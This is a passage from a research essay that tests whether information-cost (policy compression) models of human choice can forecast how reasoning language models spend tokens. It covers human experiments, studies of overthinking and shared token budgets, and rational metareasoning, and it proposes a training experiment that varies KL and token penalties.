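The formula also predicts that the logarithm of p(a) has a weight of exactly 1. When Gershman let the weight vary from person to person, 89% of the estimates in the first data set and 96% in the second fell between 0.5 and 1.5, and a model with the weight fixed at 1 explained the choices better. People with the simplest policies earned less than was possible under the theory. On a perceptual task, mice come close to the best performance their policy complexity allows, and their dopamine response to a reward is weaker when their policy is more complex.

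Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction about time in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*. They gave 198 people the four-picture task with pauses of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds, and made one key the right answer for two of the pictures. With longer pauses, people's policies became more complex and their responses slower. Participants also pressed the shared key less often when it was wrong, as we would expect if people rely less on a default when they have more time. In a second experiment, 99 people used more complex policies and responded more slowly when they had more pictures to remember. A standard rival model, in which evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold, could not reproduce how response time depended on the number of pictures.

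The theory did worse on an older data set, which Fang and Sims analysed in *Computationally Rational Reinforcement Learning*. The 78 people in it learned to match between two and six pictures to three keys, and they learned more slowly with more pictures. But with three keys, a perfect policy has a complexity of at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, however many pictures there are, so policy complexity explains almost none of the extra difficulty of six pictures over three. A model with the same penalty for every nat did not reproduce the slowdown. In the set-size test by Liu, Lai and colleagues, every picture had its own key, so the information a perfect policy needs did rise with the number of pictures.

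Fang and Sims added a second cost, for the information that a person's internal representation carries about the picture. Their combined models reproduced the slowdown, and in one of them the total information cost levelled off near 2 nats, as it would under a fixed capacity. These results are less decisive than they appear, because both combined models also used a separately fitted weight on information cost for each number of pictures. One of the two predicted individual choices worse than a model that used only policy complexity with separate weights.

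The penalty per nat may not be constant either. Liu, Gershman and Bari ran four experiments, with 97, 99, 153 and 119 people, varying the pause, the number of pictures and the pay. People consistently used simpler policies than those that would have earned the most, which suggests that complexity takes mental effort as well as time. They compared a model with no penalty for this effort, one with a penalty proportional to policy complexity, and one with an added quadratic term. The quadratic model best predicted data left out of the fit in all four experiments. In that model, the penalty for each extra nat rises with complexity, so an estimate from an easy task would be too low for a hard one. The KL penalty in RLHF, by contrast, weights every nat equally.

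The quadratic model's largest advantage came from the experiment on pay, which needed a special assumption. The larger reward for a right key was 2.5 cents in one block and 0.025 cents in the other. In the low-paid block, a person's choices could change their total pay by less than a cent, so the theory predicted that people would ignore the pictures, but they didn't. To fit the data, the researchers assumed that people valued a right answer in the low-paid block 75% as much as one in the high-paid block, though it paid a hundredth as much. A forecaster needs to know what the agent values, and here the researchers had to infer that from the behaviour itself.

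Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, point out another gap. The theory gives pressing keys at random the same penalty as always pressing the same key, yet people respond more slowly when their policy leaves the choice of key uncertain. They propose penalizing this remaining randomness at a fraction η of the existing rate, which changes the weight on the default from 1 to 1/(1 − η). They have not fitted the model to data. Gershman's estimates suggest that η is below a third for most people, since a larger value would raise the weight above 1.5.

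Liu, Gershman and Bari describe the cost in their experiments as the burden of memorizing which action goes with which picture. Participants had practised the pairings beforehand and had nothing to work out. A reasoning model uses most of its tokens to work things out, so the success of information-cost models with people is only weak evidence about how AI systems use tokens.

### Do models think longer on harder problems?

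The number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering is its closest equivalent to a response time. In a 2025 study described in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, timed the people and counted the models' tokens. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, took the most of both.

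Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the average correlation for the model DeepSeek-R1 was 0.57 within a type of problem and 0.97 across types. The first correlation accounts for about a third of the variation, and the second is based on seven points. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the finding to problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts.

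This agreement is weak evidence for an information cost, because larger problems can take more steps even without one, just as long multiplication takes more digits for longer numbers. The same objection applies to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026), which gave four models 3,000 puzzles, each asking which two of several variables determined an outcome. Output length grew linearly with the numbers of variables and observations. With more variables, the models also tended to switch from checking pairs one by one to eliminating pairs that an observation ruled out.

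Hu, Roshan and Varma conclude that models can economize on computation even when their training reward does not explicitly penalize its use. The change of strategy is better evidence for this than the length. However, puzzle size explained little of the variation in which strategy a model used (a pseudo-R² of 0.16), and reinforcement learning may favour elimination simply because elimination gets more answers right.

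If a model trades accuracy against effort, its token use should change with an effort setting. Hu and Wang tested two open models from OpenAI at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of problem. The setting barely changed token counts on arithmetic, and on the other problems its effect was small compared with the differences between tasks. They conclude that the models learned in training how much to think about each kind of problem. The match with human response times also barely changed, but this is weak evidence because the token counts barely changed. DeepSeek's effort setting, by contrast, made responses two to three times as long, so the result depends on how developers trained the model to respond to the setting.

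People and models differ more clearly in when they give up. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues, including 4,091 human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people. Part of this difference may reflect differences between models, because each model tried each puzzle only once and a weak model may both fail and produce long traces. The contrast was less clear on a task about relations between objects.

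Still, a model that stops only when it finds a convincing answer will write its longest responses on the problems it can't solve. An agent that weighed the expected benefit of further thinking against the computation it uses would give up on some of those problems.

### When more thinking stops helping

According to *Exstill* (2026), Snell and colleagues found that a small model that uses extra computation well when answering can beat one fourteen times its size on problems the small model can partly solve. On average, the returns from extra computation diminish. *Think or Not?* (2025) uses an information-theoretic rule to stop a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model early. These are its results on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions.

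| Thinking | Average tokens | Accuracy | Points gained per extra 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 68.0% | |
| Stopped earliest | 336 | 74.6% | 5.2 |
| Stopped later | 414 | 78.6% | 5.1 |
| Stopped latest | 521 | 79.4% | 0.8 |
| Full length | 952 | 81.1% | 0.4 |

*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues) models each problem as having a threshold below which extra tokens hardly help and above which success rises quickly. If the thresholds differ, the average over many problems can still look like steadily diminishing returns. The paper's method predicts each threshold, sets one token price for the whole batch, and abandons problems that are not worth that price. It beat an equal split of tokens by up to 24 percentage points. An information-cost model with diminishing returns on every problem would instead spend some effort on the abandoned problems.

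Many models seem to reason for longer than they need to. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) found that, in smaller models that process images and text, switching on reasoning roughly doubled the typical length of answers to easy questions, where it helped least. Some models put more effort into easy problems than hard ones (The Decoder, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*). *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a small add-on to decide when to stop, which shortens responses by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy.

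Whether a long answer counts as overthinking depends on the price of tokens and the value of a correct answer. In results collected by *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 83.2% of one set of problems right with 4,882 tokens per answer. After one kind of training to shorten its reasoning, it got 82.0% right with 2,821 tokens. If tokens cost $1 per million, the longer reasoning is worth paying for if a correct answer is worth more than 17 cents. On Minerva, another set of problems, the same training raised accuracy slightly and cut length by over 40%, so the extra tokens there were wasted at any price.

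In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) limited several models to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they needed. Some kept most of their accuracy and others lost much of it, so a forecast would need a separate curve of accuracy against tokens for each model.

### Several problems, one budget

If a system weighs the value of an answer against a penalty for each token it uses to think, doubling the points for a correct answer should have the same effect as halving the penalty. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard problem, the system would use most of the extra tokens on the hard one.

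In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, showing the points for each question and setting one token budget for the whole exam. When the points were assigned at random, the correlation between a question's points and the tokens spent on it was 0.00 for 5-question exams, 0.04 for 10 and 0.11 for 20. A question's position mattered much more. The models mostly worked through the exam in order and spent fewer tokens on later questions, with a correlation between position and tokens of −0.17 for 5-question exams and −0.48 for 20.

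Harder questions got more tokens, but this effect shrank from 0.33 to 0.11 as the exams grew longer, even though choosing carefully mattered more in longer exams. The five models that the researchers ran themselves made a serious attempt at 80% of the questions in the shortest exams and 40% in the longest. When asked to plan, the models spread their effort over more questions but did not direct it towards the valuable ones.

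The strongest models have similar trouble. *R^3-Bench* (2026) gave six flagship models several tasks with a shared budget. Under moderate pressure and without tools, three of the six did worse with their own allocation than with an equal split.

These results count against any forecast that assumes the system weighs computation against benefits across problems, whether the forecast measures computation in nats or tokens. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning normally scores the response to each problem separately, so the model gets no reward for saving tokens for the next one.

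### Rival forecasts

Rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991, prices each step of thinking directly. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to language models. The value of a computation c is the improvement it is expected to bring to the best available action, minus its cost:

VOC(c) = E[max U after c] − max U now − cost(c).

The agent should carry out the most valuable computation and stop when none has a positive value. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a check that would reveal the correct answer takes 1,000 tokens, with a total deduction of 0.1 points. The check is worth 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3 points, so the model should do it. If the model is already 95% sure, the check is worth −0.05 points and the model should answer without checking.

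Under an information-cost model, the cost of a check would depend on how uncertain the answer was beforehand. Settling a 60–40 question yields 0.67 nats on average and settling a 95–5 question yields 0.20, so the first check would cost over three times as much, even though both take 1,000 tokens.

Chess offers good evidence for the metareasoning account in people. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined over 12 million online games. Players thought longer in positions where extra computation would improve their move more, and this relationship was stronger among better players. A simple model based on what players actually lose by using time on the clock reproduced the main features of their behaviour. Because the games are timed, researchers can measure that loss instead of inferring it from the choices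 they want to explain.

*Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), by Zhu and Griffiths, applies an information cost to beliefs instead of actions. According to slides from the Gershman Lab, the result is Bayes' rule with the evidence raised to the power 1/(1 + λ), where λ sets how heavily computation is penalized. If the evidence favours one of two equally likely hypotheses by 9 to 1, an agent with λ = 1 ends up at 3 to 1, or 75% sure instead of 90%. This is the tilted formula again, with the log-likelihood as the reward and β = 1 + λ. Researchers could test its forecast that a language model will underrate new evidence when it has fewer tokens to think with. The formula does not forecast how many tokens the model will use.

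The simplest explanation is that models use tokens in whatever way earned reward in training. This fits their indifference to points, their persistence on hopeless problems, and the effort settings that work only when developers train for them. It also fits a finding cited by Hu and Wang that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning matched human response times less closely than the originals, with a correlation of 0.34 against 0.64. But this explanation accounts for results after the fact more easily than it predicts numbers. DeepSeek's penalty schedule comes closest to a numerical forecast, because its designers used a stopping rule with a penalty on each token to work out how length should grow with effort.

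### From nats to tokens

An information-cost forecast for a language model would need a measured default policy. In the picture task, the default is four numbers. For free text, it would be an average over every response to every prompt, which nobody can tabulate. Researchers could measure it for agents that choose from short lists. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* covers one such case, in which preselected options influence agents' choices. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to such influences, which looks like the effect of a smaller penalty for departing from the default. But the default there was an option that the experimenters had preselected, whereas in policy compression it is the agent's own most frequent action.

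With a preselected option, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort.

The forecast also needs a price per unit of computation. Companies do publish such prices. *Exstill* notes, for example, that OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. But users pay that price, and it affects the model only if developers build it into training. The coefficient β is measured in reward points per nat, not per unit of computation.

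The results in *Think or Not?* allow a crude estimate of the conversion rate from nats to tokens. On MMLU-Pro, full thinking raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.1% and used 743 extra tokens. If we look only at the chance of a correct answer, the divergence between thinking and not thinking is about 0.044 nats, which gives roughly 17,000 tokens per nat. On a set of common-sense questions, the same model's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.9% with 345 extra tokens, or roughly 120,000 tokens per nat. Neither figure is reliable, because comparing average accuracies understates the true divergence for single questions. But a forecaster who applied the rate from one benchmark to the other would have been wrong by a factor of seven.

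The rate also depends on how the system searches. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared full reasoning with a method that skips the reasoning and samples several answers for a program to check. On MiniF2F, a set of theorems to prove, full reasoning solved 34.8% of the problems with about 744,000 tokens in total, while sampling without reasoning solved 36.4% with about 190,000.

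No conversion rate between information cost and computation can hold for all problems. Yi Liu proved that a signal with only two possible values can be intractable to use well. But Liu also showed that sampling efficiently gets close to the best choice when the number of possible signals is limited and the agent may occasionally fail. A rate might therefore exist for a restricted family of problems, and researchers would have to measure it.

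### An experiment with two prices

The most direct test would train models with a KL penalty and a token penalty together and vary the two separately. If ℓ(y) is the number of tokens in a response and c is the price per token, the exact optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp([r(y) − c ℓ(y)]/β).

Each extra token multiplies a response's weight by exp(−c/β). Raising β therefore weakens the effect of the token price.

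Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a correct solution of 1,000 tokens or one of 4,000. If the reward falls by 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, the long solution scores 0.3 points less. When the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 0.05, the optimal policy almost always gives the short solution, and the average length is about 1,010 tokens. The average rises to about 1,810 tokens with β = 0.3 and about 2,430 with β = 3. Raising the KL penalty therefore makes answers longer in this example, whereas raising a penalty on computation should make them shorter.

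The accounts differ most clearly when the reference reasons at length, so the experiment would need one reference that does and one that answers briefly.

| Account | Raise β, long-winded reference | Raise β, brief reference | Raise the token price |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty as a price on computation | Shorter answers | Shorter answers | Shorter answers |
| Tilted formula | Longer answers, if training is shortening them | Shorter answers, if training is lengthening them | Shorter answers, with less effect at high β |
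| Stopping rule with a token price only | No change | No change | Shorter answers |

The experiment would take 32 training runs, one for each combination of four values of β, four per-token penalties and two references. The problems should have checkable answers and vary in difficulty. The program should subtract the KL estimate from the reward and skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the common settings distort the KL penalty. Each run should last long enough for the measured β to come close to the value the researchers set, which took more training at small β in Song and Zhu's tests. The researchers would record accuracy, tokens per answer and KL divergence, with separate figures for the reasoning and the final answer.

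They could then fit each account to 24 of the runs and forecast token use in the other eight. An information-cost model would pass if a single number of tokens per nat, estimated from the first group, predicted the lengths in the second better than the stopping rule did. They could also change the number of points the prompt offers for a correct answer after training. If the lengths did not change, the models would have learned habits suited to one trade-off between points and tokens rather than a way of weighing such trade-offs.

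No study described above includes this experiment or fits policy compression to a language model's choices. Arora and Zanette come closest, since they trained with both penalties, but they studied the effect of the length penalty. Their runs were short and their models small, so 32 such runs would be a modest project.
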